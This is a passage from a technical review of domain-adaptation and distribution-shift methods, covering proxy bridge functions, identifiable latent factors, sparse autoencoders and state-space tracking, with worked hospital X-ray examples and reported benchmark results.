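The formula works almost perfectly when the source data record the groups. The autoencoder closes a little over half of the AUROC gap between no adaptation and training on deployment labels, but only when its structure follows the graph. An ordinary decoder can use the categories for any variation that helps reconstruction, which may not be the variation that causes the shift.

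The methods rank differently by accuracy. Covariate-shift weighting appears to beat the autoencoder, although its AUROC is worse than guessing. It probably predicts the more common class for nearly every patient, which is usually correct in this simulation but useless for telling patients apart. BBSE is more than 20 points less accurate than no adaptation. Weighting by the true class proportions doesn't cause a similar drop, so BBSE must have mistaken the change in group proportions for a large change in class proportions.

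The researchers also tested three levels of noise in the proxy, at which a yes-or-no proxy matches the group 84%, about 98% and about 99.9% of the time. The table shows results for the noisiest level. The autoencoder handled the noise better than a version of the eigendecomposition for continuous data. At the noisiest level, that version did worse than no adaptation, even though the researchers helped it by placing the functions it used to approximate the distributions at the true centres of the groups. A patient's district probably indicates income correctly less than 84% of the time, so these results are optimistic for a real hospital.

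The paper adds that such models are tricky to tune. The autoencoder did better with more categories than there were groups (10 for two groups), and several data preparation and training choices affected the fit.

### Predicting without recovering the groups

Anyone who only wants predictions can skip the step of recovering the groups. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, look instead for a bridge function h(w, c), which assigns a number to each combination of proxy and concept. Its average over the proxy has to reproduce the source predictions:

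E_p[y|x, c] = Σ_w h(w, c) p(w|x, c),

where the left-hand side is the average label in the source data, here the share of patients who are ill.

In the table of infected patients, 350 of the 550 with a high temperature are ill (63.6%), and 70.9% of them live in district A. Of the 450 with a normal temperature, 33.3% are ill and 35.6% live in district A. This gives two equations:

0.709 h(A) + 0.291 h(B) = 0.636

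0.356 h(A) + 0.644 h(B) = 0.333

The solution is h(A) = 0.886 and h(B) = 0.029. If 83% of infected deployment patients with a certain record live in district A, their predicted illness rate is 0.83 × 0.886 + 0.17 × 0.029 = 0.74. The adjustment formula gives the same answer, because 83% in district A corresponds to 90% in group 1.

The bridge function h transfers because it reproduces the correct illness rate within each group: 0.9 × 0.886 + 0.1 × 0.029 = 0.80 in group 1 and 0.2 × 0.886 + 0.8 × 0.029 = 0.20 in group 0. It is therefore also correct for any mixture of the two groups. The values of h differ from the illness rates of the two districts, 69% and 27%, which depend on how many patients from each group live in each district and so change with the group proportions. Using those district rates in deployment would give 62%.

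For continuous data, Tsai and colleagues fit h in two stages of kernel regression, a flexible form of regression based on similarities between examples. They first predict features of the proxy from the input and concept, then predict the label from those features and the concept. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of groups, and the hidden variable may be continuous. But the unlabelled deployment batch must contain the proxy and the concept as well as the input, so that the analyst can learn how the three are related in deployment. After that, a prediction for a new patient needs only the input.

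The method also has a version without concepts. In the example, the two equations came from patients with high and normal temperatures, which is valid only because temperature has no direct effect on illness once the concept is fixed. Without a concept, the equations have to come from several labelled source data sets, such as records from hospitals with different group proportions. There must be at least as many hospitals as hidden groups, and the hospitals must differ enough for the equations to be independent. If the hidden variable is continuous, no finite number of hospitals is enough in general.

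In the same kind of simulation as before, the concept version performed similarly to a model trained on deployment labels, however much the group proportions changed. The comparison with the autoencoder favours the newer method because that method also had the deployment batch's proxies and concepts. But giving the deployment proxies to the eigendecomposition method did not improve it. The version with several source data sets had the best AUROC in three simulated tasks, although its lead over the strongest competitor ranged from 0.079 down to 0.009.

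The test on real images used chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset. The task was to predict whether a scan had no abnormal finding. The researchers resampled the data so that one hidden group contained women without findings and men with findings, and the other contained the remaining patients. They then varied the groups' proportions. The proxy was the patient's age, and the concept was a numerical summary of the radiologist's report.

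Adaptation with the concept recovered much of the performance of models trained on deployment data. But when adaptation used two source data sets and no concept, the adapted model was no better than kernel models that used only source data. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the source data sets may have been too few or too similar for the amount of noise.

The successful result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels in this collection come from the radiologists' reports. A hospital that has the reports for its deployment batch could extract the labels itself and would have little need for the method. Age is also a doubtful proxy. The researchers chose it because they expected it to be related to the presence of findings, but the graph requires it to be unrelated to findings within each hidden group. The successful result may therefore be due mostly to the reports.

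### Proxies that cannot separate every group

A proxy may fail to distinguish some groups at all. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drones from several manufacturers. The hidden variable is manufacturing quality, and the proxy is an expert's rating, which is the same for some manufacturers whose quality differs.

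All hidden values that give the proxy the same distribution form a "latent equivalent class". The proxy's distribution in each source data set is then a mixture over these classes. The mixture weights must differ enough between data sets that the matrix of weights has a rank equal to the number of classes. Several bridge functions may fit the source data, but under this and some further conditions they all give the same deployment prediction.

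That agreement guarantees a correct prediction only if the differences inside a merged group don't matter. Suppose group 0 in the earlier example consists of two halves with illness rates of 10% and 30%, and both are spread over the districts and records in the same way. If group 0 contains only the 30% half in the deployment batch, the illness rate for record x rises from 26% to 35%. The districts and records look the same, so any method that relies on them still predicts 26%. Rahiminasab and colleagues require the proxy to capture the differences that affect the outcome, and they say this condition cannot be tested directly.

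Their method, PQAL, assumes that proxies are expensive, as expert opinions are. It requests them where its estimate of the proxy's distribution is most uncertain, and then adjusts the source bridge function using a few labelled deployment examples. It is therefore not a method for someone with no deployment labels at all. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Labelled source data must include | Deployment batch must include | Deployment labels |
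|---|---|---|---|
| Eigendecomposition or autoencoder | Proxy and concept | Inputs | None |
| Bridge function with a concept | Proxy and concept | Inputs, proxy and concept | None |
| Bridge function without a concept | Proxy, in several data sets | Inputs and proxy | None |
| PQAL | Proxy, in several data sets | Inputs, and the proxy for some cases | A few |

The tests of PQAL include real inputs from a clinical trial on premature infants (IHDP) and from US census records (Folktables). The researchers generated the hidden variable, the proxy and the outcome themselves, so these are not tests on a real shift. The figures are mean squared errors:

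| Data | Strength of shift | A few deployment labels alone | Bridge function without a concept | PQAL | All deployment examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | Weakest | 0.057 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.032 |
| IHDP | Strongest | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Folktables | Weakest | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Folktables | Strongest | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

PQAL came close to the result with all deployment examples, and its advantage over the older bridge function grew as the shift got stronger. Part of that advantage may come from the labels, which the older method does not use. On both purely synthetic data sets, simply training on a few deployment labels beat the older bridge function at every strength of shift. When the proxy is poor, collecting a few labels may be a better use of effort than collecting more proxies.

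Rahiminasab and colleagues also offer a check that needs no labels. The analyst estimates the proxy's distribution in each data set, stacks the estimates in a matrix, and counts the clearly different directions in it. A low count means the proxy is too coarse or the data sets are too similar. The count cannot exceed the number of data sets, so data from three hospitals cannot separate more than three groups.

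### Several collections and no labels at all

Comparing data sets can reveal hidden groups even without any labels. *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift* shows how to do this when the data sets differ only in their class proportions. For example, butterflies and caterpillars look nothing alike, but if both are common in the same places and rare in the same places, they may belong to one class.

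Suppose there are two classes of insect and two sites. Photographs of butterflies and of caterpillars are both three times as common at site 1 as at site 2, while photographs of beetles are half as common. If each of these pictures can come from only one class, the class proportions differ between the sites by the same ratios. Let a₁ and a₂ be the butterfly class's share at sites 1 and 2. Then a₁ = 3a₂ and 1 − a₁ = 0.5(1 − a₂), so a₁ is 60% and a₂ is 20%.

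The result also helps classify ambiguous pictures. A blurred photograph that is equally common at both sites must be equally likely under both classes, so it belongs to the butterfly class with probability 60% at site 1 and 20% at site 2.

This is the same mathematical problem as topic modelling, which finds the subjects of documents from their word counts. Collections correspond to documents, inputs to words and classes to topics. In matrix form, the frequencies of the inputs in each collection are the product of two unknown matrices, one holding p(x|y) and the other the class proportions. The product has a unique factorization, apart from the order of the classes, under these conditions:

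- There are at least as many collections as classes, and no class's proportions across the collections are a weighted combination of the other classes'.
- Every class has some inputs that occur in no other class, like the "anchor words" that occur in only one topic.

The analyst also has to know the number of classes.

Images do not repeat the way words do, so the paper's algorithm first trains a network to predict which collection an image came from. The anchor images of a class all have the same probabilities of coming from each collection, so they form a tight cluster in the network's outputs. The algorithm counts how often each cluster occurs in each collection and factorizes the resulting table to estimate the class proportions in each collection. It then combines these proportions with the network's outputs to classify each image.

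The researchers built their collections by resampling standard image data sets. When a few classes dominated each collection, the algorithm beat strong methods that group images by similarity on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20, by as much as 30% in accuracy on CIFAR-20. It also recovered the species in subsets of FieldGuide, a wildlife image data set in which different species can look alike and members of one species can look different. The researchers stress that the comparison is uneven, because the competing methods do not use information about which collection an image came from. Training the network was difficult, and starting from weights learned by another unsupervised method improved the results considerably.

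A hospital with several unlabelled batches could use the same calculation to look for hidden subgroups of patients. It would need no proxy or concept, but it could not learn each group's illness rate without labels. The calculation also puts anything that changes together into one group, so if one site had a different scanner, images from that scanner could appear as a separate class.

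## Finding which continuous factors moved

Some hidden differences between images are matters of degree, such as how overexposed an X-ray is or how far the patient leans. Sorting the images into hidden subgroups would describe these differences crudely, so the latent variable z is instead a short list of numbers. The analyst wants to know which of these numbers have a new distribution in the deployment batch.

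### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns such a list from unlabelled images. It assumes that each image is produced by drawing every coordinate of z independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), passing z through a neural network called the decoder, and adding a little noise. The distribution z is drawn from is called the prior.

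Describing an existing image means running the recipe backwards. The exact posterior p(z|x) is usually out of reach, because it involves an integral over every possible z, so a second network, the encoder, approximates it. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate. Training repeats three steps:

1. Encode an image, and draw a z at random from the encoder's distribution, e(z|x).
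2. Decode z into a reconstruction x̂.
3. Adjust both networks to reduce the loss ½‖x − x̂‖² + β KL(e(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior, weighted by β. For a coordinate with mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). If the encoder returns m = 0 and s = 1 for every image, the divergence is zero, but the coordinate carries no information. When β = 1, placing an image at m = 1 with s = 0.5 adds 0.82 to the loss, so the total falls only if the reconstruction error drops by more than that. With β = 1 and noise of variance 1, reducing the loss raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the images under the model.

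To describe a shift, the analyst encodes the source data and the batch and compares the encodings coordinate by coordinate. Decoding a range of values for one coordinate, with the others held fixed, shows how that coordinate affects the image. If larger values make the image brighter, a rise in the average from 0 in the source data to 1 in the batch suggests, but does not prove, that exposure has increased.

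### Why a coordinate need not be a cause

Suppose the images depend on two factors, exposure e and the patient's tilt t, which are independent and standard normal in the source data. In the deployment batch, average exposure rises by 1 and nothing else changes. A VAE might learn e and t, but it might equally learn

a = (e − t)/√2 and b = (e + t)/√2,

which are the same two factors rotated by 45°. In the source data, a and b are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first turns them back into e and t produces exactly the same images with the same probabilities, so no number of source images can favour one version over the other. In the batch, a and b both rise by 1/√2, or 0.71. An analyst using them would report two moderate changes when there was one larger change.

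The encoder usually treats the coordinates as independent given the image, which can make training favour some axes over others. This preference comes from an approximation made for convenience, so the favoured axes may not match the real causes.

A rotation preserves the total size of the shift, since 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1, but some other transformations do not. For example, rotating each point (e, t) by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin also leaves the source distribution unchanged, but it turns a simple rise in exposure into a complicated pattern.

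### What several hospitals can settle

Differences between source data sets can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a second hospital sets its machine less consistently, so exposure has variance 4 there while tilt still has variance 1. Exposure and tilt are still independent at that hospital, but the rotated factors a and b have a correlation of 0.6. A model that requires independent factors within every hospital therefore rules out a and b. If the hospitals differed only in their average exposure and tilt, a and b would stay independent everywhere and the ambiguity would remain.

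Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, turn this idea into a general model. They call each data set with its own distribution a domain. If d is the domain's index, the model produces an image as

x = g(z_c, z_s), with z_s = f_d(z̃_s).

The factors z_c have the same distribution in every domain, while the distribution of the factors z_s changes between domains. Each changing factor has a standardized version in z̃_s, whose distribution is also the same in every domain. In domain d, the function f_d transforms z̃_s into z_s, acting on each factor separately and preserving the order of its values. The label depends on z_c and z̃_s.

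In the X-ray example, f_d could be a hospital's exposure setting. If a hospital's exposures average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, an image with exposure 2 has a standardized exposure of 0.5. This standardized value could help with the diagnosis if technicians use more exposure for larger patients and size is related to the disease. A method that discards everything that differs between hospitals would lose this information.

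The model assumes that standardized exposure has the same distribution at every hospital, so if a new hospital's patients are larger, it wrongly attributes their higher exposures to a different machine setting. It also assumes that the class proportions stay the same, which excludes label shift.

Kong and colleagues prove that the images, without any labels, determine each changing factor separately under these conditions:

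- The function g is smooth and invertible, so every factor leaves a recoverable trace in the image.
- The factors are independent within each domain, with smooth, positive densities.
- For n changing factors, there are at least 2n + 1 domains, and the factors' distributions differ between them in enough ways.

The deployment batch counts as one of the domains. The last condition concerns the slope and curvature of each changing factor's log-density, which give 2n quantities for n changing factors. The differences between domains in these quantities must be linearly independent. If normally distributed factors change only in their means, the curvature never changes and the condition fails, which agrees with the rotation example. Two hospitals were enough to exclude one rotation in that example, but the theorem must also exclude every curved transformation.

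The factors that change across domains are then identifiable component by component. A learned coordinate may be a stretched or reversed version of exposure, and the order of the coordinates is arbitrary, but no coordinate mixes exposure with tilt. The unchanged factors are identifiable only as a block, given a further condition on how much the domains vary, so they may still be mixed with one another. The paper calls the combined result partial identifiability.

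The researchers checked this on simulated data with two changing and two unchanged factors, for which the theorem asks for five domains. The second column of the table gives the average correlation between the true changing factors and the learned ones, and the third shows how much of the variation in the unchanged factors the learned block explains:

| Domains | Changing factors (correlation) | Unchanged factors (R²) |
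|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

These correlations can occur even when the factors are substantially mixed. In the 45° example, each learned coordinate has a correlation of 0.71 with each true factor, so 0.67 is no better than complete mixing. If a leftover rotation were the only reason a correlation was 0.90 rather than 1, a shift of 1 in exposure would still appear as 0.90 in one coordinate and 0.44 in the other. Some of the shortfall from 1 may come from harmless stretching.

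### Identifying only the group of changing factors

Few practitioners have 2n + 1 suitably varied data sets. *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number to n + 1 by guaranteeing only that each true changing factor is some function of the learned changing coordinates taken together. This separates changing factors from unchanged ones but not necessarily from each other, so a and b would count as a correct answer for e and t.

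The theorem uses only the slopes of the log-densities, so hospitals that differ only in their average exposure and tilt can be enough to find the pair of changing factors, though not to tell exposure from tilt. The paper describes the result as equivalent to component-by-component identification for recovering the true factors. Telling exposure from tilt hardly matters for a classifier, which can use a and b as easily as e and t, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to recalibrate the machine or retrain the staff who position the patients.

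Li and colleagues also drop the monotonic functions f_d and let the class proportions change. Their method, SIG, estimates the new proportions with BBSE and divides the latent factors into four groups by whether they vary between domains and whether they are relevant to the label. The theory still requires the factors to be independent within each combination of domain and label, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice. In their simulations with two changing factors, going from five to eight domains down to only two reduced the correlation with the true factors from about 0.90 to 0.62 and classification accuracy from 99.8% to 60%.

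### Attaching a parameter to each mechanism

Another way to describe a shift is to say which step of the data-generating process changed. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, draw a graph of the label and the features and call the rule that produces each variable from its direct influences a mechanism. Every mechanism that may change gets a latent parameter θ, which is the same for all examples in a domain but can differ between domains. With an X-ray score x₁ and a blood test x₂, for instance, the model could be

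p(x₁, x₂, y | θ) = p(y | θ_y) p(x₁ | y, θ₁) p(x₂ | y).

Here the prevalence and the scanner can change, but the blood test cannot.

The researchers learn from the source domains which mechanisms need a parameter. They add the domain's index to the data as an extra variable and run tests of conditional independence. If a variable remains related to the index whichever other variables one accounts for, its mechanism must have changed. In the deployment batch, Bayes' rule then gives

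p(θ | batch) ∝ p(θ) Π_i Σ_y p(x_i, y | θ),

where i runs over the patients and the sum over y replaces the missing labels. If θ₁ has moved far from its source values and θ_y has not, the description of the shift is that the scanner changed. The final prediction averages over the plausible values of θ.

Such a posterior can look informative even when the batch cannot distinguish between two changes. In a simple example from the paper's appendix, a hidden quantity Y, such as the severity of a disease, has variance θ_Y, and a measurement X adds an independent error with variance θ_X. The batch contains only X, so it determines only the sum θ_Y + θ_X. Zhang and colleagues give the two variances gamma priors with shapes 3 and 1.5, and point out that the posterior for θ_Y is then fairly narrow when the total variance is small.

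But the posterior for Y's share of the total depends only on the prior. For every batch, it has a mean of two-thirds and a 95% interval from 23% to 97%. If the measurements become more variable, this model attributes most of the increase to the patients because the analyst assumed in advance that patients vary more than measurement errors do.

The method has improved predictions in some tests. One test was to locate a device in a hallway from Wi-Fi signals recorded in a different period from the training data. The method's accuracy over the three periods was 71%, 85% and 83%, while no competing method exceeded 49%. In classifying blood cells from a new patient, it beat an ordinary neural network by only about one percentage point. The paper reports a large advantage in simulations, but five of the six comparisons with the two strongest competitors were not statistically significant at the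 5% level.

### Separating the label's causes from its effects

The models of Kong and Li assume that the latent factors are independent within a domain, while Zhang's graph is over observed features. Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, combine a latent representation with a graph, so that the latent factors may influence one another. Three groups of factors matter for the label:

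- Parents influence the label directly, as long-term smoking damage raises the risk of a disease.
- Children are direct effects of the label, such as a shadow on the lung.
- Spouses are the other influences on the children, such as an exposure setting that alters how the shadow looks.

The probability of the label is then

q(y|x) ∝ q(children | y, spouses) × q(y | parents).

Suppose a patient's smoking damage implies a 20% risk of illness, and a shadow like the one in the X-ray is 8 times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones at this exposure. The probability of illness given both is then 67%. If the disease becomes more common among smokers and the risk rises to 40%, the probability becomes 84%. If the risk stays at 20% but a new scanner produces more such shadows in healthy patients, reducing the ratio to 3, the probability becomes 43%. A representation that mixed the label's parents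 with its children might contain all the information relevant to the label, but the analyst would not know whether to adjust the risk or the ratio.

The separation also connects this model to the simpler assumptions. A change confined to the label's parents is a covariate shift, and a change confined to the label's mechanism covers label shift. The paper uses "conditional shift" for a change in how the label's children arise.

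This generality requires data from at least 2n + m + 1 domains, where n is now the number of all latent factors and m is the number of links between them in a simplified network. With 10 factors and 15 links, that is 36 domains. The theorem also restricts which factors may be closely linked, and it requires the change in the batch to be a combination of changes already present in the source domains.

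### Accuracy does not show which factor moved

The VAE-based methods do well on the usual benchmarks. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and Office-Home contains four styles of picture of everyday objects. In each test, three styles supply the labelled source data and the fourth is the unlabelled deployment batch. The table gives average accuracy. It includes two stripped-down versions of iMSDA, the method of Kong and colleagues, and GAMA, the method of Ng and colleagues:

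| Method | Office-Home | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| iMSDA trained only to predict source labels | 67.2% | 82.1% |
| The same, plus a reward for confident predictions on the batch | 75.8% | 92.0% |
| Full iMSDA, with the VAE | 76.2% | 93.5% |
| SIG | 77.8% | 93.9% |
| GAMA | 77.3% | 93.7% |

Ng and colleagues leave SIG out of their own comparison, although its published figures are slightly higher than theirs.

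Most of iMSDA's improvement comes from the reward for confident predictions, which accounts for 87% of the gain on PACS and 95% on Office-Home. That reward does not distinguish between changing and unchanged factors. Adding the VAE raised accuracy by another 1.5 points on PACS and 0.4 on Office-Home.

Each benchmark also has only four domains, while the theorem requires nine for the four changing factors the researchers used in iMSDA. On PACS, average accuracy was 92.7%, 93.5% and 92.1% with two, four and eight changing factors, so accuracy gives little indication of how many factors changed.

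Ng and colleagues prove that their prediction formula gives the same result after any invertible transformation within the parents, the children or the spouses. Two models can therefore make identical predictions but imply that different factors moved.

A better test is to change a known factor on purpose. The hospital could scan the same test object at several exposures, or brighten some source images in software, and encode the results. If only one coordinate moves, there is good reason to call it exposure. If two coordinates move by similar amounts, they are probably mixtures like a and b. If the hospital has recorded machine settings, it can do the same check without new scans.

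### One source and one new image

Sometimes there is only one source data set, and the deployment data are a handful of images unlike anything in it. The analyst then can't compare domains and has to rely more heavily on the minimal-change principle, which means choosing the explanation in which the fewest parts of the process have changed, or changed least. In the rotation example, this principle favours the correct answer, because one factor moved in the true coordinates and two in the rotated ones. It would fail if a new machine had changed exposure and tilt by 0.71 each, because only one factor would then have moved in the rotated coordinates.

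Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, study the extreme case of a single new image. They divide z into c, which determines the label, and s, which has no effect on it. The image's value of c also occurs in the source, but its value of s may lie outside the source range. They give two sets of conditions for recovering c.

If s can affect every pixel, as a camera angle does, c must take a finite number of values and s must have moved by no more than D/(2J). Here D is the smallest distance between images of the correct class and another class at the edge of the source range, and J is the greatest rate at which the image can change as s moves. For example, if the classes are at least 10 units apart and each degree of camera angle moves an image by at most half a unit, the limit is 10 degrees. Within that limit, the image moves by at most 5 units, half the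 distance between the classes, so it cannot end up nearer to the wrong class.

If s affects only a few pixels, as a change of background does, s can move any distance, provided the unaffected pixels are enough to determine c. For example, a cow is still recognizable when the background is the Moon. The condition fails if damage to the top stroke of a 7 makes it look like a 1.

In both cases, the theorems guarantee that c, the part that did not change, can be recovered. This can justify a prediction for the new image, but it does not guarantee that the learned s is the camera angle or any other real factor. A single image is also not enough to establish how the factor is distributed in deployment.

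In simulations with two classes, the method classified 69% to 78% of the new examples correctly, compared with 45% to 59% for a model trained only on source data. Each figure comes from 50 runs with one new example per run, so its standard error is about six or seven percentage points. iMSDA, an older method that needs several domains, did no better than guessing.

The researchers also added a reward for confident predictions to an existing method for adapting to corrupted photographs. The reward improved accuracy on most of 15 kinds of corruption but reduced it by about 10 points on motion blur and zoom blur. Evidently, changing a model as little as possible can still make it less accurate.

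### Sparse autoencoders

Another way to name factors is to fit a sparse autoencoder to the activations inside a trained network, which are the numbers one layer passes to the next. The autoencoder represents these activations with many units, only a few of which are active for any one input. A common version keeps the k largest unit values, sets the rest to zero, and reconstructs the original activations from those k values. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognizable concept.

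A sparsity penalty can remove the rotation ambiguity when the factors are sparse. Suppose a pacemaker and a chest drain each appear in 5% of X-rays, independently. If each object has its own coordinate, an average of 0.10 coordinates are active per image. If the coordinates are rotated by 45°, both are generally active whenever either object is present, and the average rises to 0.195. Penalizing active coordinates therefore favours the separate representation. This does not work for exposure and tilt, which have some value in every image.

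An analyst can describe a shift by listing the units that are active more or less often in the batch than in the source. If the pacemaker unit is active in 5% of 1,000 source images and 20% of 500 deployment images, the difference is about nine standard errors. A rise to 8% would be 2.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence when the analyst is comparing 10,000 units, because about 500 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by chance. A change in class proportions also alters how often disease-related units are active, so the comparison should use source data resampled to the new proportions or be made within each predicted class.

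Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use such units to detect unfamiliar photographs. They train a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers of an image classifier. For a new image, they measure how closely its active units match the average pattern for the predicted class, then average over the layers. To name a unit, they give a vision-language model the 25 training images that activate it most strongly and ask the model to describe briefly what the images share.

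Across eight collections of images from outside the classifier's training data, the method averaged an AUROC of 92.4% with a vision transformer, against 89.4% for the best of seven competing methods. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, the averages were 89.6% and 89.3%. The advantage on the vision transformer came mostly from images that look nothing like the training photographs, such as handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. On SSB-Hard, the most difficult collection, the method tied with the best competitor on the transformer and was 8 points behind on ResNet-50.

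Noise, blur and similar corruptions were easier to detect in the earlier layers than in the last layer, where corrupted images were hard to tell apart from ordinary photographs. Some collections with unfamiliar content were easiest to detect in the last layer. A difference confined to the early layers therefore suggests a change in image quality, though the pattern varied between collections.

### Whether the units keep their meaning

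Each unit's name comes from source images, but the unit may respond to something else in the batch. For example, a unit named "pacemaker" might also respond to a metal button on a hospital gown that no source patient wore, and the analyst would then wrongly report more pacemakers.

The 2026 study by Karmacharya and colleagues provides some evidence of this problem. They found that the names of the active units matched what the images showed better for ordinary images than for shifted ones. They treat the drop in agreement as a useful sign of a shift, but it also means that the names are less reliable on the shifted images, which are the ones the analyst is trying to describe.

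Sparse units have also been disappointing inputs for classifiers that must work under distribution shift. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a language model's internal activations. Under covariate shift, probes built on sparse-autoencoder units often generalized worse than ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations. A unit that matches a concept well in the source data may miss some of the forms the concept takes elsewhere.

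Before reporting that a concept has become more common, the analyst should look at the deployment images that activate the unit most strongly and at a random sample of those that activate it more weakly. Comparing the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the two data sets also helps, because a much larger error on the deployment batch means that the units don't capture part of what is new.

### Transport maps

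A transport map describes a shift without using latent factors. It moves each source example so that the moved examples have the same distribution as the batch. Many maps can do this, and the optimal transport map is the one with the smallest average movement, usually measured by squared distance. In the exposure example, the optimal map adds 1 to every image's exposure and leaves tilt unchanged. For a table of patient records, the analyst can restrict the map to a few columns to get a readable summary such as "recorded weight is 4 kg higher".

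The map represents every shift as movement, even when only the class proportions have changed. Suppose the prevalence in the X-ray example rises from 10% to 30% while the scores within each class stay the same. The average score rises from 0.21 to 0.64, so the map raises the source patients' scores by 0.42 on average. An analyst might conclude that the scanner now gives higher readings, when the batch actually contains a larger share of ill patients. A mixture model would represent the same data as a change in proportions.

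## Tracking a shift over successive batches

A hospital that receives a new batch of X-rays every week could describe each batch separately, but it would then lose what the earlier batches showed. A state-space model keeps that information. It has a latent state θ, such as the average exposure of the images, which moves a little between batches, and it treats each batch as a noisy measurement of the state:

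θ_t = θ_{t−1} + drift

y_t = θ_t + noise

Here y_t is the average exposure measured in week t. The drift and the noise are random with mean zero, and the analyst has to supply a variance for each.

### One update

Suppose last week's estimate of the shift in exposure was 0, with a variance of 0.01. Drift adds 0.04 to the variance, so this week's prediction is still 0 but its variance is 0.05. The new batch has 100 images, whose exposures have a standard deviation of 1, so the noise in their mean has a variance of 0.01. Their mean exposure is 0.6.

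The Kalman filter, the standard method for such models, moves the estimate part of the way from the prediction to the measurement. That fraction is called the gain:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) = 0.83.

The new estimate is 0.83 × 0.6 = 0.50, and its variance is (1 − 0.83) × 0.05, or about 0.008. Next week's update starts from these two numbers.

The choice of drift variance matters a great deal. The table shows what happens after many weeks with three settings:

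| Drift variance | Gain | Lag if exposure rises by 0.2 every week | Typical error if exposure stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

With the lowest setting, the filter treats most of a real change as noise and reports a 95% margin of ±0.06 around an estimate that is 1.9 too low. With the highest setting, the estimate nearly equals the latest batch mean, so earlier batches have almost no effect on it.

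In this simple case, the analyst can estimate the drift variance from a long series of batches. The difference between one week's mean and the next has a variance equal to the drift variance plus twice the noise variance. The analyst can calculate the noise variance from the spread of exposures within a batch, then subtract twice that amount.

### STAD

Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, apply the idea to a classifier. Test-time adaptation means adjusting a deployed model using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. Their method, STAD, replaces the network's last layer and leaves the rest alone. It uses the feature vector h that the network computes just before the last layer, and assumes that each class forms a cluster of such vectors:

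p(h) = Σ_k π_{t,k} p(h | w_{t,k}).

This is the mixture model used for label shift, except that the latent centre w_{t,k} of class k can drift from batch to batch. The mixing weight of class k in batch t is π_{t,k}.

One version of STAD uses bell curves and amounts to a Kalman filter for each class. Its cost grows with the cube of the number of features, so the researchers also built a lighter version that scales every feature vector to length 1 and tracks only its direction. Two numbers control the lighter version: κ_trans is high if the centres move slowly, and κ_ems is high if the clusters are tight. For each batch, it repeats three steps similar to EM:

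1. Give each image a probability of belonging to each cluster, proportional to π_{t,k} exp(κ_ems w_{t,k}·h).
2. Point each centre in the direction of κ_trans times the previous centre plus κ_ems times the sum of the images, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Set each mixing weight to the average of its cluster's probabilities over the batch.

The centres start at the source classifier's last-layer weights. STAD also uses each new batch to revise its estimates for the previous few batches. The experiments often set κ_trans to 1,000 and κ_ems to 100, which gives the previous centre at most the weight of ten images.

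Step 3 estimates the mixing weights from the current batch alone. With 64 images and 62 classes, as in one of the tests below, the weights are far too noisy to report as class proportions. *BayesTTA* (2025) instead adds up the class counts over all batches so far. This gives steadier proportions, but the hundredth batch supplies only about 1% of the total, so the method responds slowly to a late change in prevalence.

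### Where STAD gains and where it does not

The main tests used three collections of images that changed gradually in reality:

- Yearbook has 33,431 portraits of American high-school students, labelled by gender. The training portraits date from 1930–1969 and the test portraits from 1970–2013.
- EVIS has 57,600 web images of ten kinds of electronic product and vehicle, with training images from 2009–2011 and test images from 2012–2020.
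- FMoW-Time has 141,696 satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, with training images from 2002–2012 and test images from 2013–2017.

The researchers ran each test once with the classes shuffled and once with the images sorted by class, so a batch might contain only one class. The table compares the lighter STAD's accuracy with that of three of its seven competitors. BN recalculates the averages the network uses to normalize its internal values. LAME pushes similar images in a batch towards the same class. T3A averages the features of confidently classified images to get new class centres, without modelling the drift.

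| Method | Yearbook, shuffled | Yearbook, sorted | EVIS, shuffled | EVIS, sorted | FMoW-Time, shuffled | FMoW-Time, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.3% | 81.3% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| BN | 84.5% | 70.5% | 45.7% | 14.5% | 67.6% | 10.1% |
| LAME | 81.6% | 82.7% | 56.7% | 69.4% | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| T3A | 83.5% | 83.5% | 57.6% | 57.3% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| STAD | 85.5% | 84.5% | 56.7% | 62.1% | 68.9% | 86.3% |

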